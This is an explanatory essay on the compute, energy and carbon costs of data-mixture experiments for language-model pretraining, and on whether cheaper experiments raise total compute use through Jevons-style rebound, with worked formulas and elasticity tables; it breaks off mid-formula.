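# The compute and energy cost of data-mixture experiments, and whether cheaper experiments raise total use

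## What data-mixture experiments are, and what Jevons observed about coal

Developers train large language models on text from many sources, such as web pages, computer code, academic papers and encyclopedias. The proportions of these sources are called the data mixture, and they partly determine how well a model does mathematics, writes programs or answers questions. No formula gives the best proportions in advance, so developers train many small models on different mixtures and compare the results before they train the large one. These experiments use chips, electricity and money. If testing a mixture costs a tenth as much, will developers use less computing in total, or more?

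In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain was burning more coal because better steam engines had made coal power cheaper. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox, since one might expect better engines to reduce coal use.

### Pretraining, domains and mixtures

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of making a language model. The model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next token.

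In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) define a domain as a group of data, as broad as everything from one source or as narrow as a single topic within it. They developed their mixing method while building Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Most companies don't publish their mixtures, but the Olmo 3 team published theirs in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). They made a training mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.31 trillion.

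| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Encyclopedic text | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The team deliberately made the two columns differ. They had 137 billion tokens of code and trained on 409 billion, so they made about three passes through the code on average, but they left much of the web text out of training. They also divided the web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gave them 480 subsets to weight.

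A mixture over *n* domains is a list of *n* non-negative weights that add up to one. The training budget is usually fixed, so a larger share for code means a smaller share for something else. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians have long studied problems of this kind. The taste of a food also depends on the proportions of its ingredients, and raising one proportion lowers at least one other.

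### Why a mixture has to be tried out

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write the search for the best mixture as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\mathbf{k}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{k}} L\big(\theta(\mathbf{k})\big)$$

Here **k** is a mixture, θ(**k**) stands for the parameters that result from training on it, and *L* is the trained model's error on text held back for testing. θ(**k**) takes the most compute to obtain, because each mixture requires its own training run. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) also note that the full effect of a mixture shows only after training, and that the expense can lead developers to settle for a mixture that is not the best one.

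Mao and Du found that several domains that looked weak on their own became useful in combination, above all with web text, so scoring each domain separately is an unreliable way to set its weight. They reanalysed public results from RegMix, an earlier mixing method whose developers had trained 512 models, each with only one million parameters, on different mixtures of 17 domains. Mao and Du's statistical model has 153 terms, one for each domain and one for each pair of domains. A pair's term measures how far the two together lower or raise the error beyond what their separate contributions would predict. They found that this model, though fitted to results from such small models, still ranked mixtures well at larger scales.

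So developers have to test combinations, and there are far too many to test them all. If the only choice is whether to include each domain, *n* domains allow 2ⁿ combinations, counting the empty one. That is 1,024 for ten domains and almost 17 million for the 24 web topics of Olmo 3. For its 480 web subsets, the number has 145 digits. Restricting the search to combinations of a fixed size reduces the number considerably, since 24 topics make only 276 pairs, but it still rises steeply as the combinations get larger.

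All of that happens before anyone chooses the proportions. If the six sources in the table above are weighted in steps of one percentage point, there are about 97 million possible mixtures.

### Proxy models, swarms and the final run

Developers test candidate mixtures on proxy models, which are small and take little compute to train, instead of training a full-sized model on each candidate. They use the results to predict how a larger model would perform if trained on the same mixture. The larger model, for which they are choosing the mixture, is the target model. A set of proxy models, each trained on a different mixture, is a swarm.

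Chen, Murray and colleagues describe a three-step procedure that many current methods share. Developers first train a swarm of proxy models and test each one. They then fit a statistical model that predicts test performance from the mixture weights. Finally, they use the statistical model to search for the mixture with the best predicted performance, which takes almost no compute because it requires no further training.

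Data-mixture experiments are useful only if small models rank mixtures in the same order as large ones. *Olmix* tested this by training proxy and target models on the same mixtures and comparing the rankings. Proxy models of 15 million parameters or more agreed closely with a target of one billion parameters, with a rank correlation above 0.89 (a value of 1 would mean identical order). At one million parameters the correlation fell to 0.73, which *Olmix* considers too low to guide a decision. An experiment can therefore use too little compute to be worth running, and some of the compute that very small proxies appear to save is offset by less accurate rankings.

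Data-mixture experiments are a kind of data ablation, an experiment that adds, removes or reweights training data to see how the trained model changes. Na and colleagues define an ablation study by the set of mixtures it compares and the set of texts used to evaluate the resulting models, so a swarm is one way to run a large ablation study.

The computation used in these experiments is usually measured in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, and the amount of computation it represents depends on the chip. Chen, Murray and colleagues estimate that finding a good mixture by hand-tuning or exhaustive search can take thousands of GPU hours. They also found that the number of proxy models needed in the swarm rises in proportion to the number of domains into which the data are divided. Their own rule is to train three times as many proxy models as there are domains,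 plus three, which makes 75 for 24 web topics and 195 for the 64 domains at the end of their longest test. Developers keep adding, splitting, revising and discarding datasets during a project, and each change can require a new mixture.

The final training run produces the released model. Development compute is the compute used for everything before that, including experiments, searches and failed runs. A single experiment is small next to the final run. The largest experiments behind the Olmo 3 base models trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, while the final pretraining run of the largest model trained 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with the product of those two numbers, so the final run needed about 1,760 times as much. Total development compute depends on how many experiments a developer runs, which may well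 depend on how much compute each one takes.

### Jevons on coal

Clark and Foster (2001), in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, describe Jevons as best known for helping to found neoclassical economics, and also as an early contributor to ecological economics. The second reputation comes from his book *The Coal Question*, in which he argued that using fuel more economically leads to greater consumption of it. British industry ran on coal, the mines were finite, and a common reply to anyone who worried was that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas".

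Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If ironmasters learn to make a ton of iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually, Jevons thought, the increase in the number of furnaces more than offsets the reduction in coal burned by each. He allowed that this might not happen within every industry, but argued that cheaper iron would then stimulate other industries that also burned coal.

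Jevons's main case was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. As Jevons wrote, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Each later improvement, by Newcomen, Smeaton and Watt among others, made the engine affordable to more users. In 1769 an average engine raised 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. By 1859 the average Cornish engine raised 54 million and the best one 80 million. Jevons put the gain at "ten or fifteen-fold" in the first edition and "at least ten-fold" in the second, where he also indicated doubt about the 1859 figures. They may be for 112 pounds of coal instead of the 84 in a bushel, in which case the gain was about sevenfold for the average engine and elevenfold for the best.

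In Jevons's most striking example, Scottish ironmaking, coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

Jevons excluded coal burned in household grates, about a third of the total, from his argument, though later retellings tend to omit this. He wrote that if families burned less at home, most of the coal saved would stay in the ground for later generations. His argument was about coal used in production, where saving coal lowers the price of something other people want to buy.

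Jevons's evidence is weak on causation. Coal use rose after engines improved, but Britain's population and trade were growing in the same decades, and some of the increase would have come anyway. To isolate the effect of the engines, he would have needed to compare Britain with a Britain that had kept the old ones, which was impossible. Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, calls the paradox extremely difficult to test empirically and finds weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence that later authors have offered for it.

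The later history of British coal does not settle whether efficient engines raised demand for it either. Output kept rising for almost half a century and peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data. By 2025 it was 120 thousand tonnes, according to the government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026). Jevons had considered wind, water power and electricity as substitutes for coal and dismissed them all. Other fuels did eventually replace it, so output could have collapsed whether or not efficient engines had raised demand earlier.

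### Rebound and backfire

Economists now use the term "rebound" for the share of an expected saving that is lost because people use more. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre of more than 500 studies and reports, gives the example of a 20 per cent rebound, which leaves 80 per cent of the expected saving. If rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total use rises. This is called backfire, and it is what Jevons claimed for coal.

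Suppose a laboratory runs 100 proxy models to compare data mixtures, at 10 GPU hours each, for a total of 1,000 GPU hours. A new method needs only one GPU hour per model, so the expected saving is 900 GPU hours. If the laboratory responds by running 400 models, it uses 400 GPU hours and saves 600, so the rebound is 33 per cent. At 1,000 models the rebound is 100 per cent, and above that the laboratory uses more compute than it did before the new method. The outcome depends on how much demand for experiments rises when each one takes less compute.

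These extra proxy models are direct rebound, which is increased use of the thing that became cheaper. Sorrell separates it from indirect rebound, as when drivers of efficient cars use their petrol savings to pay for a flight abroad. A laboratory could likewise run no additional mixture experiments and give the idle chips to another project. Jevons described this effect in the first edition of *The Coal Question*, where he wrote that coal saved by one industry is "only saved from one use to be employed in others". Indirect rebound is harder to measure because the extra use is recorded in the accounts of other projects or industries.

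Sorrell reads the evidence as showing that backfire happens, but not as a rule. He estimates that direct rebound is probably less than 30 per cent for home heating and cooling in rich countries, and perhaps closer to 10 per cent for cars. He thinks backfire is more likely for technologies with very many uses, such as steam engines and electric motors, especially when producers adopt them early in their development. He gives thermal insulation as an example of the opposite kind. Mixture testing fits neither description well, because producers do it and the practice is young, but choosing training text is a narrower task than powering machines.

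### Experiments, money and energy

People discussing cheaper experiments often conflate the number of experiments, the money spent on them and the energy they use. "Ten times cheaper" can mean that a better method needs a tenth of the computation, or that the method is unchanged and the rent for a chip has fallen by 90%. The invented figures below assume a starting rent of $2 per GPU hour and the same type of chip throughout, so energy use is proportional to GPU hours.

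| Case | Experiments | GPU hours | Money | Energy (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1,000 | $2,000 | 1 |
| Method needs a tenth of the computation | 400 | 400 | $800 | 0.4 |
| Same method gain, stronger response | 2,000 | 2,000 | $4,000 | 2 |
| Rent falls to a tenth, method unchanged | 400 | 4,000 | $800 | 4 |

The second and fourth cases have the same number of experiments and the same bill, but the fourth uses ten times the energy. Neither the number of experiments nor research spending alone is therefore enough to tell whether a cheaper method backfired. Strictly speaking, the fourth case is not rebound, because lower rent does not itself save energy.

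Whether the total includes the final training run also matters. Chen, Murray and colleagues report that their best mixture brought a one-billion-parameter model to a given performance in about a third of the training steps needed when each domain's share matched its size. A developer who stopped there could save enough energy to offset the training of a great many proxy models, but one who trained for the full length would get a better model and save no energy.

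## How a training experiment is converted into GPU hours, energy and carbon

Few developers publish how much electricity their mixture experiments use. Anyone who knows a model's size, the number of tokens it trained on and the type of chip can estimate the amount in four steps. The steps are the same for a small proxy model and a final training run.

### From parameters to kilograms of carbon dioxide

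The first step is to count the computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

A model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to predict the next token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. This estimate leaves out smaller items, such as the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

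The second step converts operations into time:

$$\text{GPU hours} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600}$$

Peak speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum number of operations per second for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

Energy and carbon follow by multiplication:

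$$\text{kWh} = \text{GPU hours} \times \text{kW per GPU} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{PUE}$$

$$\text{kg CO}_2 = \text{kWh} \times \text{carbon intensity of the grid}$$

Server overhead accounts for equipment other than the GPUs, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

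Suppose a developer trains a proxy model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The other values in the table come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which uses them for the Texas computing cluster where the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3.

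| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| Time | 1.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ (989 trillion × 0.40 × 3,600) | 84 GPU hours |
| Energy used by the GPUs | 84.3 hours × 0.6 kW | 51 kWh |
| Energy used by the data centre | 50.6 kWh × 1.74 × 1.2 | 106 kWh |
| Carbon dioxide | 105.6 kWh × 0.332 kg per kWh | 35 kg |

A team that trains one such model on each of 64 mixtures uses about 5,400 GPU hours and 6.8 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, and emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $2 per GPU hour, the GPU time costs about $10,800. For comparison, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts one passenger's return flight between San Francisco and New York at 1.2 tonnes.

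### Utilisation and the problem with very small models

The least certain inputs are utilisation and power per GPU. The next table changes only those two for the same 64 runs.

| Utilisation | Power per GPU | GPU hours | Energy | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 650 W | 4,300 | 5.9 MWh | 1.9 t |
| 40% | 600 W | 5,400 | 6.8 MWh | 2.2 t |
| 40% | 700 W | 5,400 | 7.9 MWh | 2.6 t |
| 20% | 600 W | 10,800 | 13.5 MWh | 4.5 t |
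| 20% | 400 W | 10,800 | 9.0 MWh | 3.0 t |
| 10% | 300 W | 21,600 | 13.5 MWh | 4.5 t |

GPU hours vary fivefold across these rows, but energy varies only 2.3-fold because the assumed power is also lower in the rows with the lowest utilisation. This assumption is plausible because a chip that is idle much of the time usually draws less power, but power may not fall as fast as utilisation.

Published training runs suggest that 40% is optimistic. Patterson and colleagues report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained at 24.6 trillion operations per second on chips with a peak of 125 trillion, or about 20% of that peak. Morrison, Smith and Strubell list 234,475 GPU hours for pretraining the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about six trillion tokens. Applying the six-operations rule to those figures gives about 30%, though the true figure is somewhat higher because the rule omits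 some of the computation.

The same check on DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows that the utilisation figure also depends on which peak speed is used. DeepSeek (2024) trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters and used 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining. Each chip therefore averaged 343 trillion operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation was only 17% of that higher peak.

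When the inputs are well known, the conversion can be quite accurate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from a general formula that DeepSeek-V3 would need about 2.5 million GPU hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million for its full training.

This conversion is less reliable for very small models. Their calculations are often too small to keep all of a chip's arithmetic units busy, so the chip spends more of its time moving data and starting new operations. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, by Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), reports the energy used to train two models, with 20 million and 700 million parameters, on the same 1.7 trillion tokens. The larger model had 35 times as many parameters but used only ten times as much energy, 8 MWh against 0.8 MWh.

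With 40% utilisation, 600 watts and a PUE of 1.2, and leaving out server overhead as the measurements did, the formulas give 3.6 MWh for the larger model and 0.1 MWh for the smaller. Training the larger model therefore took just over twice the predicted energy, and training the smaller took about eight times. Idle arithmetic units may not explain the whole gap, since work tied to vocabulary size also takes a larger share of a small model's computation. Developers cannot assume that shrinking a proxy model 35-fold will cut its energy use 35-fold.

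### Different chips, and rated and measured power

Adding up GPU hours from different chips does not give a meaningful measure of computation. Patterson and colleagues report that training one translation model, on eight chips at a time, took 672 chip hours on Nvidia's P100, 156 on the second generation of Google's own chips and 48 on the fourth. A laboratory that switched to faster chips could therefore report far fewer hours while running more experiments.

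Morrison, Smith and Strubell counted GPU hours on two kinds of chip for Olmo 3. Generating training data took about 4.9 million GPU hours on AMD chips, counting each half of a chip as one GPU. They estimated that each half drew 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100. They said that the two kinds of GPU hour were not comparable in computing power, but one of their summary tables adds them together.

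*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) recommends counting operations when comparing laboratories, because running time and electricity both depend on the chip, and carbon also depends on the local grid. It acknowledges that this count omits the energy and money spent on memory, and that two programs for the same model can do very different amounts of work. Operations are also the wrong unit for deciding whether total energy use rose. If new chips do three times as much computation per kilowatt-hour, a laboratory can double its computation and still use a third less electricity.

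Power per GPU should come from measurement where possible. Many estimates instead use rated power, the manufacturer's figure for the most a chip or server should draw. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), estimates based on rated power for servers with eight H100s differed from measured power by 27 to 37%, while a statistical model fitted to measurements differed by 11.5% on average.

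An H100 is rated at 700 watts. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), H100s averaged 696 watts at the peak of a stress test and 72.5 watts when idle. Real training falls in between. Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured 620 to 649 watts in pretraining but only 272 to 361 watts in a later stage that trains the model on human or automated preferences between answers. Power also varies within a run. Morrison, Na and colleagues saw it drop from over 600 watts to just over 100 whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model.

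The factor of 1.74 for server overhead is less well supported than the power readings. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying 1.53, for equipment inside the server, by 1.14, for other computing equipment. It derived both numbers from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system at peak load. Morrison, Smith and Strubell applied the factor to H100s without measuring the overhead of H100 servers.

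Without the factor of 1.74, the energy estimate for the single run in the worked example falls from 106 kWh to 61 kWh. Morrison, Na and colleagues left the factor out, so they called their totals a lower bound. Patterson and colleagues measured the whole server's power per chip, so multiplying their readings by 1.74 would count the same equipment twice. Energy figures from these three papers are therefore not directly comparable.

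Location can affect carbon emissions more than any of this. Patterson and colleagues report emissions of 0.478 kg per kWh for the grid that supplies Google's data centre in Iowa, and 0.080 after subtracting the clean electricity Google had bought on that grid for the same hours. The worked example emits 50 kg at the first rate and 8 kg at the second, for the same electricity use.

### The number of experiments

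Schwartz and colleagues express the total cost of a research result, *R*, as a product of three quantities:

$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

*E* is the computation needed to process one example, *D* is the number of examples in the training data and *H* is the number of experiments. In the worked example, *E* is six billion operations per token, *D* is 20 billion tokens and *H* is 64. The relation is a simplification, because the computation per example can differ between experiments and because it leaves out repeated passes over the data.

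Schwartz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers often underreport *H*. Six years later, Morrison, Na and colleagues found that most reports still gave the cost of one training run, *E·D*, but not the number of runs that came before it.

This omission makes rebound hard to see. A smaller proxy model lowers *E* and a shorter run lowers *D*, so both savings appear in the published figure for a single run. If developers respond by testing more mixtures, *H* rises, but a paper that gives only the figure for one run will show the saving and not the increase. Even a paper that gives *H* for its own experiments cannot show how many experiments the developers would have run with a more resource-intensive method.

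### What the usual figures leave out

DeepSeek reported that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for the stages after that. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the total came to $5.576 million. The company stated that this excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", although many people who repeated the number dropped that qualification. The total therefore would not include the cost of any experiments on the data mixture.

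Failed and abandoned runs use electricity too, but they are also often omitted. Multiplying the electricity use of one run by the number of mixtures in a paper's results table leaves them out. Morrison, Smith and Strubell included them for Olmo 3, where development as a whole took 82% of the GPU hours.

Evaluation usually takes less computation than training. Processing a token without training on it takes about two operations per parameter instead of six, so a test set 1% as long as the training text adds about 0.3% to the computation. Evaluation's share rises when the proxy runs are short, or when the model must generate long answers, which uses chips less efficiently.

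Some experiments start from a partly trained model. If every run in the worked example started from one shared model trained on 100 billion tokens, training that model would take about 420 GPU hours. That is small compared with the 5,400 GPU hours for 64 mixtures, but more than the 337 for four. How much of it to count toward the experiments depends on whether the developer had already trained the shared model for another purpose.

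Idle time adds much more to GPU hours than to energy. By the readings above, if an H100 sits idle for as long as it works, its reserved hours double, but the chip uses only about 12% more energy. The rest of the server may add more. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, but some industry experts told them that the share could reach 50% in commercial use.

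These choices come up even in careful accounts. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents ran machine-learning experiments for a month. The team counted 2,020 GPU hours, including only the time jobs were running and leaving out an unrecorded warm-up period and some early jobs that had no central log. Applying a measured average to the whole period instead gave 2,146 hours, or 6% more. A count of training hours would also leave out the agents' use of DeepSeek's models, which cost about $3,340, compared with $4,040 for the GPUs.

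Manufacturing the hardware also causes emissions. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) distinguish between operational emissions, which come from running the equipment, and lifecycle emissions, which also include those from making the chips and buildings. Like most researchers, they estimated only operational emissions.

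Morrison, Na and colleagues estimated the emissions from manufacturing at 463 kg of carbon dioxide per GPU, or 0.013 kg per GPU hour when spread over every hour of a four-year life. This adds about 1.1 kg, or 3%, to the worked example's 35 kg. The increase would be 13% if the electricity were as clean as Google's adjusted figure for Iowa. Nvidia does not publish the emissions from making its chips, so the team used an earlier estimate for another model's servers, and the true figure could be quite different.

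### How an estimate for a search fell 88-fold

In 2019 Emma Strubell and two colleagues estimated that a neural architecture search, an automated search for a better model design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Researchers at Google had run the search, training about 15,000 candidates and finding a design they called the Evolved Transformer. Two years later Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who had run the search, recalculated the emissions based on how it was actually run.

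| Calculation | Emissions |
|---|---|
| 2019 estimate: full-size models in an average US data centre | 284 t |
| Same data centre and chips, with the small models actually used | 15.2 t |
| Google's actual chips and data centre as well | 3.2 t |

The Google researchers had compared candidate designs on a small proxy task and scaled up only the best ones. The proxy models used less compute per training step by a factor of 2.3, and each step processed an eighth as much text. Strubell's team had assumed full-size models throughout, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high.

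The remaining factor of almost five came from the equipment. The search took 32,633 hours on Google's chips, but would have taken 117,780 on the older P100s that Strubell's team had assumed. Google's data centre also had a PUE of 1.10, against a US average of 1.58.

Strubell's team was estimating the search for an average American data centre, and on those terms the error was 18.7-fold. It is therefore a little unfair to treat the 88-fold correction as the size of the mistake, as people often do. Patterson and colleagues also admitted that the necessary details were scattered across several parts of the original paper.

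Some journalists then also misreported the search's emissions as those of training a single model. Developers can reuse a design once they have found it. According to Patterson and colleagues, using the Evolved Transformer in one later Google model, Meena, saved about 15 times as much carbon as the search had emitted. Mixture searches can also save more carbon than they emit, but developers will probably reuse each mixture in fewer models, because they keep changing their data.

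An outsider could easily make the 2019 mistake with mixture experiments. Suppose a team reports comparing 64 mixtures for a model with one billion parameters, and a reader assumes that every run was like the one in the worked example. The reader would estimate 5,400 GPU hours. But if the team used proxies with 100 million parameters and trained each on two billion tokens, the experiments needed only a hundredth of the computation. GPU hours would fall by less than that if the smaller models used the chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation, the experiments would take about 216 GPU hours, so the reader's estimate would be 25 times too high.

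Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should measure and publish the energy use of large experiments so that others do not have to reconstruct it. They also conceded that outsiders would have no way to verify a paper's claims about the experiments before its final training run.

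## Economic theory: when cheaper experiments raise total compute use

Developers' response to cheaper experiments depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity used for each 1% fall in price. For mixture experiments, the price can be measured in GPU hours per experiment.

### The condition for backfire

Suppose an experiment takes *c* GPU hours, and the number that a developer runs is

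$$N = A\,c^{-\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the elasticity and *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the size of the team. Total use is the number of experiments multiplied by the hours each one takes:

$$cN = A\,c^{1-\varepsilon}$$

As *c* falls, total use falls if ε is below 1 and rises if ε is above 1, because the exponent is then negative. If ε is exactly 1, total use stays the same because the number of experiments grows by the same factor as *c* shrinks. Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022) describe this last case in *Sustainable Computing*, writing that training models ten times more efficiently will not reduce demand if developers train ten times as many.

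The table shows what happens when each experiment takes a tenth of the GPU hours it took before.

| Elasticity | Number of experiments | Total GPU hours | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10% of the original | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 200% | 211% |

If the compute needed per experiment falls by a factor of *r* and the number of experiments rises by a factor of *n*, rebound is (*n* − 1)/(*r* − 1). The laboratory in the earlier example, which went from 100 proxy models to 400, had an elasticity of 0.6.

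Energy economists often use the elasticity of demand as an estimate of rebound, the share of the expected saving that is lost to extra use. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) explains that an elasticity of 0.5 means a rebound of 50%. That holds for small improvements, but with the same elasticity, rebound is 41% if the compute per experiment halves and 24% if it falls tenfold, because each extra experiment then uses so little. A rebound figure from a study of slightly more efficient refrigerators therefore can't be applied to a method that cuts the compute per experiment tenfold.

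The values in the table are only illustrations. Researchers have estimated elasticities for tokens bought from finished models, but mixture experiments are a different product. The formula also leaves out the rest of the developer's computing, and it assumes that unneeded chips stand idle and that the elasticity stays constant however many experiments the developer has already run.

### When the search is a small part of the cost

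If mixture search takes a share *s* of a project's compute, and the developer runs no extra experiments, cutting its cost by a factor of *r* leaves

$$1 - s\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

of the original total. With *s* = 0.1, a tenfold cut saves 9%. Even a search that cost nothing would save only 10%. The share is hard to know from outside. Development took 82% of the GPU hours for Olmo 3, but mixture search was only one part of that.

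Backfire is also limited when the search is a small share of the project's compute. With an elasticity of 1.3, the tenfold cut doubles the compute used for the search but raises the project's total by only 10%.

Experiments also take people's time. Suppose a proxy run uses 10 GPU hours at $2 each, and setting it up and reading the results takes another $20 of a researcher's time. If the run then needs only one GPU hour, the compute price falls by 90%, but the full price falls by only 45%, from $40 to $22. A developer with an elasticity of 1.3 to the full price would run 2.2 times as many experiments and use 22% of the original GPU hours. Total use would rise only if the elasticity were above 3.9. Automating the researcher's work would bring the full price closer to the compute price and make backfire more likely, though AI agents doing that work would also use compute.

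### When the chips are always busy

A developer that owns its chips, or has reserved them for years, will usually try to keep them all in use. On a full cluster, a mixture search that needs less compute lets the next job in the queue start sooner. Total GPU hours stay the same, whatever the elasticity of demand for mixture experiments. Electricity use could rise slightly, since very small proxy models often leave a chip partly idle, unlike a large training run.

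In the short run, then, rebound is 100% by construction, and the cluster's usage records can't show whether the method made any difference. Total compute use can change only when the developer next decides how many chips to buy. It may buy fewer because the same research needs less compute, or more because each chip produces more useful results.

A developer that rents chips can give them back, but the cloud company will try to rent them to someone else, so the developer's savings may not reduce compute use in the data centre.

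### When further experiments are worth less

A developer that weighs costs against benefits keeps running experiments until the next one is worth no more than it costs. The elasticity therefore depends on how quickly the value of the next experiment falls as the developer runs more. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the number of experiments halves the value of the next one. Backfire occurs only if doubling the number reduces that value by less than half.

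For a single search over a fixed set of domains, the gain from each extra proxy model probably falls faster. Under textbook assumptions, the squared error in the estimated best mixture is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of proxy models. Close to the best mixture, the performance lost is roughly proportional to the squared error. The gain from one more proxy model therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*², which implies an elasticity of 0.5. If developers value each gain in performance equally, a tenfold cut in compute per proxy model would reduce total use to about a third of its previous level.

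Domains rarely stay fixed, though. Under the *Olmix* rule, 24 web topics need 75 proxy models, and 240 narrower topics would need 723. If each proxy model took a tenth of the GPU hours, a developer that moved from 24 topics to 240 would still use 96% of the original total. New datasets can also lead to more experiments, because they can make an old mixture out of date.

The freed compute may also go to work whose returns diminish more slowly. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier uses of computing levelled off once markets matured, but that models trained to reason in steps have no such limit because they keep improving with more compute. Wiesner and colleagues expect developers to reinvest even very large efficiency gains.

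However, endless improvement is not enough to cause backfire. Wiesner and colleagues describe performance that grows with exponential increases in compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance, and each addition is worth the same, the elasticity is exactly 1 and total use stays level. Total use rises only if later improvements are worth more than earlier ones. That could be true if a slightly better model wins most of the customers, but Wiesner and colleagues' argument about saturation does not establish that competition works this way.

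### When a better mixture justifies a larger final run

Cheaper experiments may let a developer find a better data mixture than it otherwise would. The same number of GPU hours of final training then produces a better model, which may make a larger run worthwhile.

Suppose a project uses 100 units of compute, 10 for the search and 90 for the final run. Cutting the search to 1 unit reduces the total to 91. If the developer then makes the final run 10% larger, the total returns to 100, and if they make it 20% larger, the total rises to 109, even though they ran no extra experiments. The effect disappears if the more efficient method only finds the same mixture with less compute.

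A better mixture can also shorten the final run. In this example, a saving as large as the one in *Olmix* would cut the final run from 90 units to 30, saving 60 units, far more than the 9 saved on the search. Whether the developer keeps the saving or uses it to train a better model depends on its demand for performance, which may be much more elastic than its demand for mixture experiments.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better training methods will probably raise spending on AI compute, both in real terms and as a share of GDP. Many people had predicted instead that developers would need fewer chips, after DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models with relatively little compute. Epoch AI's argument is about better methods in general, so it applies to mixture searches that use less compute only to the extent that they lead to better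 models.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) divides economy-wide rebound into direct, indirect and macroeconomic rebound. Macroeconomic rebound works through changes in prices and incomes across the economy.

| Type | Response to cheaper mixture experiments | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
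| Direct | The team tests more mixtures | The team's own records |
| Indirect | The developer uses the freed hours or money elsewhere | The developer's total compute |
| Macroeconomic | Chip rents fall, or better models create new demand | The use of chips by everyone |

One macroeconomic channel is the price of the resource itself. If a more efficient method reduces demand for chips, rents fall and other customers use more. For small changes, the share of the saving lost in this way is approximately

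$$\frac{\text{demand elasticity}}{\text{demand elasticity} + \text{supply elasticity}}$$

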